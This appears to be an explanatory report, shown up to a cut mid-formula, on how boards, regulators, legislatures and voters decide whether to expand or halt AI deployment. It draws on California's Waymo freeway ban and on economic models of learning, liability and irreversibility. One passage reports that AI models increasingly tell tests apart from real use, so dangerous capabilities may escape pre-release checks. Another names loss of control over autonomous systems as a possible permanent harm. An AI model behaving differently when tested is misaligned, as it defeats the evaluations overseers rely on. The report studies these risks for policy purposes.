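# How oversight bodies decide whether to expand or halt AI deployment under uncertainty and irreversibility

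## What is being decided, by whom, and what counts as a mistake

Oversight bodies decide how widely people may use an AI system while its benefits and harms are still becoming known. An oversight body is any group with the power to expand or stop a deployment, such as a company board, a regulator, an elected council or legislature, or voters. These decisions are difficult because real use is often the best source of evidence about a system, but it also causes the harm.

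A recent case from California shows the kind of choice oversight bodies face. On 11 November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses self-driving cars, barred the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, from every freeway in the state but left them on city streets. Three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. According to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), Waymo said the Route 101 encounters had caused no injuries or collisions, but the DMV still found "an imminent hazard to public safety". The freeway ban stands until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the fault, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after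 construction zone incidents*.

### Expand, hold, restrict or halt

Like the department, most oversight bodies have more options than yes and no. A body can expand a deployment by allowing more users, places or functions. The DMV did this in November 2025, when it opened the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California to Waymo (CBS News, 2025, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). A body can also hold, keeping use where it is and refusing the next step. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to its head of safety systems (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

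Restricting a system means keeping it in use but limiting what it may do. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules adopted in April 2026 that let the department limit a company's fleet size, its locations, its speeds and the weather its cars may drive in. Halting a system means ending its use altogether, as would happen if the department revoked Waymo's permit. An oversight body can also make different decisions about different parts of one system. The November order halted driverless freeway trips but left street service unchanged, which amounted to a restriction on Waymo's operation as a whole.

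### Four kinds of oversight body

A company's board can stop a release before any outsider has seen the product, and it has the best claim to the information the engineers have. OpenAI has one of the more fully documented arrangements. A Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that controls the business, has an effective right of approval over the business's actions on safety and security. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the committee can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair may attend every meeting of the business's board and receives the same information as that board. On safety questions, the members must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. The nonprofit's directors owe their legal duties to that mission and to the public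 as its beneficiaries, and the Attorney General supervises the nonprofit as a charity.

How much such a committee sees in practice is less certain. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, cites court testimony in which the chair described two formal requests to delay a model and no resistance to them. The group also found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have their own staff for this work. Other developers mostly promise less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies and found board-level oversight of risk at only three, one of which (Anthropic) had no designated risk committee. At most of the twelve, the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead. These scores measure only written policies,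 and a board may do more or less than its documents promise.

A regulator can impose its decision on a company that disagrees. California's DMV grants, modifies and revokes permits for autonomous vehicles. Before it allows commercial service, it must find that a company's testing rules out an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The rules don't define that phrase, as the law firm Covington points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The department sees what companies must submit, including a safety case (a documented argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) covering at least fourteen areas, and reports of collisions, system failures, stranded vehicles and miles driven. It answers to the state government, the legislature that wrote its mandate and the courts. It can also come under considerable pressure, as when the Teamsters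 union vowed to sue over the April rules and leading state and federal politicians promised to overturn them.

Regulators also share authority. The California Public Utilities Commission (2026), which separately authorises robotaxi passenger service, approved a wider service area for Waymo in August 2026, three months before the DMV closed the freeways.

Legislatures decide who will rule on AI products and by what test, but seldom rule on a single product themselves. A 2012 California law requires the DMV to regulate both the testing and public use of autonomous vehicles, according to the DMV's permit announcements. Another state law, SB-53, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for a violation, according to Stelling and colleagues. Legislators learn about a system mainly through hearings, agency reports, lobbying and constituent complaints,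 so their information tends to arrive late and in summary. They answer to voters. A city council answers to the people who live where the system operates, but it has only the powers that the state or national government leaves it. California's April rules, for instance, let local emergency officials clear driverless cars out of an area during an incident, but the state still controls the permit.

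An electorate decides directly through ballot measures or indirectly by choosing the people who fill the other bodies. A ballot measure usually puts one fixed text to a yes-or-no vote. If the measure is a ban, voters who would prefer a freeway restriction cannot vote for one. Most voters rely on news reports, campaign messages, videos of incidents and their own experience, and few have much reason to read a safety case, since a single vote rarely changes the result. Voters answer to nobody for their decision, but they live with its consequences, as do people in other places and later years who had no vote.

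### Beliefs, and the worth of a choice left open

None of these bodies knows whether a new system does more good than harm. Each has a belief, meaning a probability that the system is beneficial, and revises it as evidence arrives. How much a piece of evidence should change that belief depends on how much more likely a harmful system is to produce it than a beneficial one. A single car straying into a work zone might change the DMV's belief only slightly, because good software makes some errors too. The November incidents were stronger evidence because, according to the department, they happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar incidents in May.

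A cutoff belief is the probability that a system is beneficial below which a decision-maker stops using it. Suppose a beneficial system would help the public each month as much as a harmful one would hurt it. A short-sighted decision-maker, who compares only present benefits and harms, would stop once the probability fell below one half. A decision-maker who also valued learning from further use would continue at probabilities slightly below one half, because a few more months might show that the system is beneficial and should be used for years. If those months showed that it was harmful, the trial could end then.

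That reasoning holds only if ending the trial ends the harm. A step is irreversible if, once it proves harmful, nobody can undo it, or can do so only with great difficulty. A regulator can order cars off a freeway within a day, but nobody can recall an AI model once strangers have downloaded copies of it. Older industries such as aviation became safer by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues argue that some possible AI harms, such as biological weapons made with AI help and loss of control over autonomous systems, could remove the chance to learn this way because they would be permanent or global.

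When a step might be irreversible, delaying it has value because it keeps the choice open until more is known. Economists call this option value. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, compares three courses. A firm that deploys at once pays a cost it cannot recover. A firm that waits commits no money and can use better technology later, but it learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation. A firm that runs a pilot pays a limited cost to learn this before making the larger decision. Uncertainty can therefore be a reason to wait or a reason to start small. However, the model covers only one firm's profits, and the irreversible loss in it is money spent on installation. An oversight body must consider losses to other people, and for some systems even a small pilot could cause a large loss.

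The decision then depends heavily on where the missing knowledge will come from. Learning by deploying requires real use and goes faster with wider use; a thousand cars will meet an oddly marked lane closure sooner than ten will. Learning by waiting comes with time and research, whatever the scale of use, as when researchers devise a better safety test. If waiting will supply most of what an oversight body needs to know, the only loss from waiting is that the benefits arrive later. But a body that insists on certainty before deployment may wait indefinitely if the knowledge it needs can only come from deployment.

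### Two mistakes and one yardstick

An oversight body can err by expanding AI deployment or by halting it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. In this report, either decision counts as a mistake if it differs from the one a decision-maker would make with the same information after counting everyone's gains and losses.

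A trial deployment is limited real-world use that produces information as well as benefits and harms. Under-experimentation means stopping or refusing a trial that would have been worthwhile, given what it would teach and its effects on everyone. Over-experimentation means continuing or widening a trial when its benefits and lessons no longer justify its harms. "Everyone" includes road workers as well as passengers, and people in other cities who would benefit from what the trial revealed. These definitions don't settle how much risk to a worker a quicker journey is worth, and people will still disagree about that, but any assessment has to count the effects on both the worker and the passenger.

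By this measure, an oversight body can follow its mandate and still make a mistake. The test that Covington describes for California permits concerns the risk the vehicles pose. Whether the department should weigh that risk against what riders lose without the service depends on how it interprets "unreasonable" in that test.

The words "the same information" also rule out judging by hindsight. Whether a trial ends in an accident depends partly on luck, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether the decision to continue was sound. Waymo said the Route 101 encounters injured nobody, but driverless cars had entered a zone where people were working, and the department acted on the danger without waiting for a casualty. The state's public dashboard listed 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in 2026 by 19 November, and Waymo vehicles were in 536 of them, according to Land Line's *California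 to Waymo* (2026). Those totals are little help in judging whether permitting the cars was a mistake without the miles driven and some account of fault. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, while its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

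No such dashboard exists for the harms of a halt. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that losing the freeways could change the taxis' routes, the length of rides and their price. Some riders will presumably switch to cars with human drivers. Waymo claims 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human-driven vehicles (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). If anything like that figure holds on freeways, the ban will cause some injuries, but nobody will be able to identify the people who would otherwise have escaped them. A person hit by a robotaxi can be identified, and there is quite possibly a video of the crash, so any body that fears blame has a reason to lean towards halting.

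The difference is smaller for some other kinds of AI. Harms from general-purpose systems can be just as hard to count. Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on the prevalence of AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail remain limited. And a company that loses revenue to a halt has a strong incentive to publicise the losses it causes.

### Testing is a separate decision

Testing before release and trial deployment both produce evidence, but more of one does not substitute for the other. California law separates them for autonomous vehicles. A company must test first with a safety driver aboard and then without one, covering at least 50,000 miles in each phase for light vehicles, before it may apply to offer a commercial service. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025 and had to report when a safety driver took over, according to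 the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). This testing takes place on public roads, so it also exposes bystanders to some risk. It does not include ordinary public use, which brings the benefits and many of the surprises.

A body can therefore do too little testing and too much trial deployment at once. A board that releases a model to millions of people after a week of checks makes both mistakes if another month of checks would have easily caught the fault. A regulator can also do the opposite, demanding more test miles long after it could learn the same things faster from a small public service. Extra testing has a further limit for general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

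A halt can be harder to reverse than it looks, because it stops the learning that comes from deployment and so can remove the evidence that would justify lifting it. California's order bars driverless testing on freeways along with passenger trips. Waymo has said that it will keep testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, which will show how the software responds to cones and patrol cars but less about how the cars fare when nobody is there to take over. If a halt cuts off every source of new evidence, a body that imposed it on a mistaken belief may never discover the mistake. Halts also become harder to reverse over time as engineers leave, investors move their money and officials grow reluctant to reopen a settled question.

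## Models of a single decision-maker who learns by trying

Economists study the value of a trial by imagining one decision-maker who must choose between a known option and an uncertain one. They call this a two-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who knows what one slot machine pays and can learn about a second only by playing it. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, gave the problem a form simple enough to solve by hand, and Strulovici (2009), in *Learning While Voting*, built a model of voting on it. A decision-maker acting alone should try the uncertain option only while their belief that it is the better one stays above an exact cutoff. That cutoff is a useful standard for judging what real oversight bodies do.

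### A safe option and an uncertain one

Keller and colleagues had drug trials in mind, in which a health authority chooses between an established drug with a known cure rate and a new one that is either much better or little better than a placebo. A hospital board would face a similar choice if a company offered it an AI system for catching rare diseases that doctors miss.

The hospital's present methods are the safe option and yield a known benefit of s a year. A bad AI system yields nothing. A good one makes catches at random times, averaging λ a year, and each catch is worth h, so its average yield is g = λh a year. Because g is larger than s, the board would want a good system but not a bad one. The board knows all these numbers but doesn't know which kind of system it has.

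This is good-news learning, in which successes arrive at random and silence lowers confidence. A single catch proves that the system is good, because a bad system never makes one, but silence is weaker evidence because good systems have quiet periods too. Let p be the probability that the system is good, and λ the average rate at which a good system makes catches. Over a short period dt, a good system stays silent with probability 1 − λdt and a bad one with probability 1. After such a silence, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, lowers p by λp(1 − p)dt. Over a silence of t years, the odds that the system is good (p divided by 1 − p) shrink by a factor of e^(−λt). If good systems make a catch every two years on average, a board's estimate of p that starts at 0.50 falls to 0.38 after one silent year and 0.27 after two.

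### When to give up

The system's expected yield is pg. A short-sighted board stops when pg falls below s, which puts its cutoff belief at s/g.

A far-sighted board also counts what it might discover by continuing. When it is on the point of giving up, its future is worth s a year for ever. At a discount rate of r, that stream is worth s/r today. A success would raise it to g/r. Successes arrive at an expected rate of λp, so the board is indifferent between continuing for a moment and stopping when

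pg + λp(g/r − s/r) = s.

On the left are the system's expected yield and the value of a possible discovery, and on the right is the safe benefit that the board gives up. Writing μ for r/λ and solving for p gives the far-sighted cutoff:

p = μs / (μg + g − s).

The cutoff is always lower than s/g. If the board is very impatient or successes are very rare, μ is large and the cutoff rises towards s/g, because the board has little to gain from learning.

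Suppose the present methods yield 1 a year. A good system makes one catch worth 6 every two years on average (λ = 0.5), which yields 3 a year, and the board discounts the future at 10 percent a year. The short-sighted cutoff is 1/3, or 0.333, and the far-sighted cutoff is 0.2/2.6, or 0.077. If both boards start with a belief of one half that the system is good and see no catches, the short-sighted board stops after about 1.4 years and the far-sighted board after about 5.0.

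Half of all good systems make no catch in the first 1.4 years, so the short-sighted board abandons them, while the far-sighted board abandons only one in twelve. The far-sighted board also keeps a bad system for five years, losing each year the benefit of 1 that the old methods would have yielded. On balance it still does better, with a discounted average of 1.75 a year against 1.50 (never trying the system would yield 1). The short-sighted board would have done just as well by adopting the system permanently on the first day and ignoring all the evidence, since it stops only when both options have the same expected yield.

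Even a far-sighted board sometimes drops a good system, as Keller and colleagues point out, but the cause is bad luck rather than too little experimentation. A board that discounted the future at 50 percent a year, perhaps because its members expected to leave soon, would stop when its estimated probability that the system is good fell to 0.2, after 2.8 years.

The cutoff also depends on whose gains from learning the board counts. If ten hospitals pooled their results and cared about their joint benefit, the formula in Keller and colleagues' paper would put their cutoff at about 0.01. They would reach it in under a year, because ten trials produce evidence ten times as fast as one. If each hospital cares only about itself, each is tempted to let the others run the trials and then copy whatever works. When all the hospitals behave alike, they stop at the same cutoff as a single hospital would,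 0.077 in this example. They therefore experiment too little for their joint benefit, even though no board has miscalculated.

In this model, a board should use a system fully or not at all. Doubling the scale of a trial doubles both its cost and the speed of learning, so if a small trial is worth running, a larger one is better. A board needs another reason to start small, such as irreversible harm or a firm that the regulator cannot trust.

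### Accidents instead of successes

For many AI systems, accidents are the most informative events. One more uneventful robotaxi trip provides little evidence, but a serious crash may provide a lot. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, reversed the model so that failures are the informative events. In their example, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350 after a series of incidents in which lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787 Dreamliners.

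In the simplest version, a good system never has an accident, and a bad one has accidents at random at a rate of λ a year, each costing h. The safe option costs s a year. One accident proves that the system is bad, so the decision-maker abandons it. Each month without an accident makes the decision-maker more confident that the system is good.

Let the safe option cost 2 a year, and let a bad system have an accident every two years on average, at a cost of 6 per accident, or 3 a year. A good system is then 2 a year better than the safe option and a bad one is 1 worse, as for the hospital. A far-sighted body plans to use the system until the first accident and then return to the safe option. That plan costs a discounted average of about 2.17 a year if the system is bad and nothing if it is good. Since the safe option costs 2, the trial is worthwhile unless the body is more than 92 percent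 sure that the system is bad. A short-sighted body refuses the trial once it is more than 67 percent sure that the system is bad. As probabilities that the system is good, the cutoffs are again 0.077 and 0.333.

A body waiting for a success loses confidence as time passes without one, and it ends the trial when its confidence falls to the cutoff. A body watching for accidents gains confidence as long as none occur, so once it starts, it continues until something goes wrong. The cutoff then affects only the decision to start, and under-experimentation with this kind of technology usually means refusing to begin. For example, a short-sighted body with an initial belief of 0.2 never starts and never learns, while a far-sighted one with the same belief starts and may still be using the system decades later.

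An oversight body is more likely to over-experiment once a trial is under way. After five years without an accident, a belief that started at 0.50 has reached 0.92, and a body that was cautious at first will find it hard to refuse a company that asks to add vehicles or expand to another city.

Few real systems avoid accidents entirely. Keller and Rady also study the case in which good systems fail occasionally. An accident then lowers confidence that a system is good but doesn't prove that it is bad. Suppose good systems have an accident every ten years on average and bad ones every two. A body that was 80 percent confident that a system was good would be 44 percent confident after one accident and, if another followed immediately, about 14 percent confident. It could reasonably continue deployment after the first accident and stop it after the second. California's response to Waymo's work-zone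 incidents in May and November roughly fits this pattern.

### Why a quiet record can mislead

Silence is evidence of safety only if somebody would have noticed an accident. Suppose an oversight body hears of only one accident in five. A bad system that has an accident every two years on average will then produce a reported accident only once every ten years, so silence should raise the body's confidence much more slowly. The table shows the probability that a system is good after a period of silence. The starting probability is one half, and either a good system's successes or a bad system's accidents happen every two years on average.

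| Years of silence | Waiting for a success | Watching for accidents, all reported | Watching for accidents, one in five reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

After five years without a reported accident, a body that wrongly assumed full reporting would be 92 percent sure the system was good, when the evidence supported only 62 percent. A bad system would have five accidents, on average, by the time the body heard of one. Bengio and colleagues found only limited data on scams and fraud assisted by general-purpose AI, so a lack of reports about such AI may reflect weak monitoring more than a lack of harm.

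Rare accidents cause a similar problem even when monitoring is perfect. Suppose a bad system's accidents were ten times rarer and ten times worse, so that the average harm per year stayed the same. Five years without an accident would then raise the body's confidence only from 0.50 to 0.56. The far-sighted cutoff would rise from 0.077 to 0.25, because the body would learn so little before an accident happened.

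### Approval, withdrawal and liability

Regulators seldom run the trials themselves, so Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, add to the model a firm that runs them. They compare three ways of controlling the firm: approval before launch, withdrawal after launch, and liability for the harm it causes.

The analysis starts with an ideal planner who controls everything. Before launch, the planner pays for tests and can reject the product, test it further or launch it. After launch, evidence arrives at no direct cost, but a bad product does harm for as long as it stays on the market. The planner should reject the product before launch if confidence that it is good falls to a low level, withdraw it after launch at a somewhat higher level, and launch it only at a still higher one. The planner may therefore be right to keep testing a product that it would not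 leave on the market, because a test costs only money.

An unregulated firm, by contrast, would launch without testing and never withdraw the product, because in the model it earns the same whether the product is good or bad. How a regulator should respond depends on how much of a good product's benefit the firm keeps. The maker of an ordinary household product may keep most of it, but a vaccine maker keeps only a small part, because vaccination also protects people who didn't buy the vaccine.

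When a firm keeps the whole benefit and must pay for all the harm, it faces the same gains and losses as society, so liability alone is enough to make it test, launch and withdraw at the right moments. When other people share in the benefit, full liability makes the firm too cautious, because it pays for all of the harm but receives only part of the benefit. It gives up testing too early and withdraws too early. Henry and colleagues conclude that courts should award less than full damages in that case.

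A power to order withdrawal burdens the firm less than liability does. Suppose the regulator orders withdrawal at the same level of confidence at which a liable firm would withdraw voluntarily. A bad product leaves the market at the same point either way, but under a withdrawal rule the firm pays nothing for the harm done before then. It therefore has more to gain from reaching the market and keeps testing for longer.

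A regulator that must also approve the launch can prevent a premature one, but the firm still decides when to abandon its tests. If the firm keeps most of the benefit and pays for none of the harm, it will test poor products for too long. The regulator should then apply the ideal planner's standards for approval and withdrawal, and add some liability. If the firm keeps little of the benefit, it will give up too early. The regulator should then drop liability and make both standards more lenient than the planner's, accepting more bad launches so that firms will test more products. A government limited to one approach should prefer liability where the benefits to others are small, and approval combined with withdrawal where they are large.

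Henry and colleagues find roughly this pattern across industries. Makers of most consumer products face liability but need little prior approval. New drugs take an average of twelve years from pre-clinical testing to approval in the United States, and drug makers rarely face liability unless they withheld information. Aircraft fall in between. Boeing's 737 MAX took 394 days from first flight to certification, and a government audit found that one manufacturer had approved 90 percent of the design decisions for its own aircraft.

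The model fits actual regulation only loosely, though. Drug approval is strict where the model favours leniency, and Henry and colleagues suggest that research subsidies explain the difference. They treat the light certification of aircraft as consistent with their result, but after two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, it is equally plausible that certification was light because the regulator had grown too close to the industry. They acknowledge that regulators in general face this danger, but their model leaves it out.

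AI companies differ in how much of their products' benefit they keep. A robotaxi company captures much of it through fares. A developer that lets anyone download an AI system for free keeps very little, so lenient approval and no liability would be best under the theoretical model. But that conclusion assumes the regulator can withdraw a product that turns out badly, and regulators cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

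### When the firm holds the evidence

Henry and colleagues assume that everyone sees the results of the firm's trials. They defend this assumption for drugs by pointing out that the law requires firms to disclose clinical trial results and any later information on side effects. Yet they also describe how Merck learned of cardiovascular risks from its drug Vioxx and did not adequately warn doctors. Some of the evidence of adverse effects that Merck obtained after approval did not reach the regulator or the medical community.

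*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a regulator overseeing a firm that learns privately and, at any given belief, wants to go further than the regulator would. The firm therefore has little reason to report honestly, and the regulator does not know what the firm is capable of learning. Bad-news learning can be especially dangerous here, because each month without a disaster leaves the firm just optimistic enough to continue, although a regulator with the same belief would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism.

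In the earlier example, a good system gains the public 2 a year and a bad one loses it 1, so a body that considered only the present would stop once the probability that the system is good fell below 0.333. A firm that received the full gain but bore only a tenth of the loss would continue until that probability fell below 0.048.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a flat fee and a hard limit. The regulator charges the firm once to take part, leaves it free to continue or stop below the limit, and forbids anything beyond it. Below the limit the firm's private knowledge is useful, because if the firm wants to stop, the regulator would want that too. At the limit the firm must stop, however optimistic it is. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this to a regulatory sandbox, which lets firms try out products under supervision. The European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up such sandboxes. The regulator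 should move the limit only when its own beliefs change, so it needs its own expertise. Because the rule guards against the worst case, it will hold back some firms that have learned that their product is safe.

A firm can also avoid learning whether its product is harmful. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a firm that must divide its resources between building a product and investigating the product's harms. They mention that OpenAI disbanded a team working on long-term risks after not providing the computing power it had promised them. In the model, the regulator can act only after launch. It can fine the firm for proven harm, investigate the harms itself, or try to ban the product without proof.

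Figueroa and colleagues found that the rules that produce the best regulatory decisions after launch give the firm no reason to investigate beforehand. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so evidence of harm could only bring the firm a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such a product and the firm earns nothing, but proof of the harm would not help the firm because the resulting fine would take all its profit. To make investigation worthwhile, the rules must allow some worse decisions later, for instance by capping fines where the expected harm is large or by permitting bans without proof where it is modest.

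The best arrangement depends on who can investigate more cheaply. Figueroa and colleagues would leave most of the investigation to regulators in aerospace, where methods for judging harm are well established, and to firms in digital platforms, where regulators struggle to keep up. Henry and Ottaviani (2019) go further in *Research and the Approval Process*, finding that when evidence is costly enough to gather, society does best by giving the firm authority over the decision. This is presumably because a firm that expected a refusal would not pay for the research.

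### What the models leave out

The bandit models treat the payoffs as known. The hospital board knows how often a good system makes a catch and what each catch is worth, and is unsure only whether its system is good. An oversight body facing a new kind of AI may not know how often a harmful version would cause an accident, or how bad the accident would be. After five years without an accident, the probability that the system is good is 0.92 if bad systems have an accident every two years on average, but 0.56 if they have one every twenty. Those five years provide only limited evidence about which rate is right.

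Most of these models also assume that reports are honest and complete. The decision-maker in Keller and Rady's model sees every accident, but California's DMV depends partly on incident reports from companies that could lose their permits.

The system also stays the same during a bandit trial, whereas developers often update AI systems, so last year's record may not apply to this year's version. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for a harmful technology that becomes safe over time and for side effects that appear only after a delay. When the firm also knows more than the regulator, they recommend that the regulator limit how fast use may grow and adjust that limit as it learns.

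The assumption that matters most for AI is that harm stops when use stops. A far-sighted body will try a system that is 92 percent likely to be bad only because it expects to suffer one accident and then return to the safe option with no lasting harm. Sometimes stopping is itself expensive, and Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study when a regulator should then commit not to revisit an approval. Damage can also continue after a halt. If the first accident also caused damage of 10 a year for ever, a far-sighted body would need to be at least 81 percent confident that the system was good before trying it. A short-sighted body that ignored the lasting damage would still go ahead at 33 percent.

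## Models in which deployment cannot be undone

Two independent papers published in 1974, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, explain why a permanent step calls for more caution than its expected harm alone would justify. Arrow and Fisher considered natural land. A government that preserves a valley this year can still flood it next year, but it cannot undo the flooding. If better information about the valley's worth is coming, flooding it now gives up the chance to use that information. Henry called this the irreversibility effect. It applies even to a decision-maker who cares only about average outcomes.

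### What a permanent step costs

Suppose a city council is thinking of closing its housing advice office and giving the work to an AI system. A good system would leave residents better off by 1 a year, and a bad one worse off by 1 a year. The council thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the system is good, and a study in other cities will show in a year whether it is. For simplicity, the council looks only two years ahead and gives both years equal weight.

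If the council could easily reopen the office, it should switch at once. It would gain 0.2 on average in the first year. In the second, it would keep the system if it worked well and drop it if it didn't, gaining 0.6 on average, for a total of 0.8.

Now suppose the advisers would find other jobs and the council could never rebuild the office. Switching at once yields 0.2 a year, or 0.4 in total. Waiting for the study yields nothing in the first year and 0.6 in the second. The council should wait, even though switching at once has a positive expected benefit in both years. It should switch at once only if it is at least 67 percent sure that the system is good, compared with 50 percent if it could reopen the office.

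If the council switches permanently, it will have no way to avoid a loss of 1 in the second year, which has a 40 percent chance of happening. Being able to avoid that loss is worth 0.4, twice what the council gains in the first year. Closing only one of ten branch offices would make every number a tenth as large, so waiting would still be better. A small permanent step is worth taking early only if it brings something extra, such as evidence that the council could not get otherwise.

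The usual reply is that delay also causes permanent losses, since a tenant who needed better advice this year cannot get it retroactively next year. If a good system were worth 3 a year instead of 1, switching at once would yield 2.8 and waiting only 1.8. Refusal could also be final if the supplier's offer lapsed after a year, in which case switching now would yield 0.4 and waiting would yield nothing. Without a study, the council would know no more next year than it does now, and waiting would yield 0.2 compared with 0.4 for switching. The case for waiting therefore depends on information arriving without anybody using the system, and economists who model AI disagree about whether it will.

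### When time brings the knowledge

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one whose output grows faster. With probability q, there will be a disaster, meaning that the new technology will turn out to have many harmful uses. If this happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and each has a probability η of being unable to switch back to the old one.

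If a disaster is coming, it arrives at random at a rate of λ a year, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. This is learning by waiting, because each year without a disaster lowers q.

A planner acting for everyone should move a sector to the new technology when

N − O > qλη × [O/(r − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(r − g_N)].

Here N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, r is the discount rate, and δ is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output. This version assumes the new technology suits every sector equally well. The left side is the extra output the sector would gain now. On the right side, qλη is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and traps the sector. The bracket contains what a trapped sector loses for ever, which is the old technology's output plus any damage beyond the new technology's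 output.

As q falls and the new technology improves, more sectors pass the test, beginning with those where the damage would be smallest. Adoption should therefore be gradual, typically starting slowly and speeding up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

A working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), includes a numerical example. The chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back. The old technology grows at 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, but almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent.

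Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. Damage grows with capability, so the technology would do more harm to sectors that could not stop using it. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's total benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little of it. By their formula, the faster-growing technology should still enter its first sectors sooner, after about 9 years rather than 18, but by year 30 it should have reached only about 14 percent of sectors, compared with 29 percent for the slower-growing one.

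This result depends on assuming that damage grows with capability. In an *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman reran the example with damage of a fixed size. Faster growth then called for faster adoption, and adoption was much quicker at both growth rates than in the original example. They argue that many of the dangers people expect from generative AI grow with capability, since a system that writes better will also write better disinformation. That is plausible for deliberate misuse but less clear for harms from a system's mistakes, which may become rarer as the system improves.

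The example is also sensitive to the share of sectors that cannot switch back. If that share were one in ten instead of one in two, the formula would give full adoption of the slower-growing technology after about 22 years instead of about 43. The numbers are loose guesses, as Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge. They got the 20 percent chance of a disaster by doubling a survey estimate of existential risk from AI, to allow for lesser harms.

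In this model, private firms would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, Acemoglu and Lensman note that disinformation may be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for a democracy. A separate tax for each sector could correct both problems, but the government would need to know the damage in every sector. A single tax rate could delay adoption but could not correct the order. A simpler alternative is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leave the other sectors unrestricted. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some ban of this kind is better than no regulation whenever firms in every sector bear less than the full damage.

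Their assumption about learning is the most open to challenge. They defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many possible misuses without widespread adoption, but they accept that early adoption might in practice help people learn, or might add to the risk.

### When only use brings the knowledge

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reversed that assumption. In his model, society discovers harm only by using AI, and the more it uses AI, the more likely it is to discover any harm. The article later published in *Economic Policy* (Gans, 2025) keeps the main conclusion that such learning generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible.

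The model has two periods, treated here as years. In the first, an oversight body chooses a share x of full adoption, between 0 and 1. Full adoption brings a benefit of 1 a year. AI is harmful with probability q, in which case full adoption also does damage of 4 a year. If AI is harmful, the body finds out by the end of the first year with probability x, so half adoption gives it a 50% chance of finding out. The body then chooses a share for the second year, when gains and losses count 0.9 times as much as in the first.

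If the body could learn nothing, it would adopt when 1 − 4q is positive, that is, when the chance of harm is below 25 percent.

Suppose the body can learn and can also reverse its decision. Full adoption brings 1 − 4q in the first year and reveals whether AI is harmful. In the second year the body continues only if AI is harmless, which adds an expected value of 0.9(1 − q). The total is 1.9 − 4.9q, so the body should adopt fully whenever the chance of harm is below about 39 percent. When that chance is between 25 and 39 percent, the body accepts an expected loss in the first year to find out whether AI is harmful. Partial adoption is never best, because a small trial would produce too little evidence to change the body's mind, and any trial big enough to do so would be better at full scale.

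Now suppose adoption is irreversible, so the share in use can rise in the second year but never fall. If AI proves harmful, the body is stuck with a share x that loses 3 a year for each unit of adoption. Provided the body would expand after a year without bad news, its total expected value is

0.9(1 − 4q) + (1 − 1.3q)x − 2.7qx².

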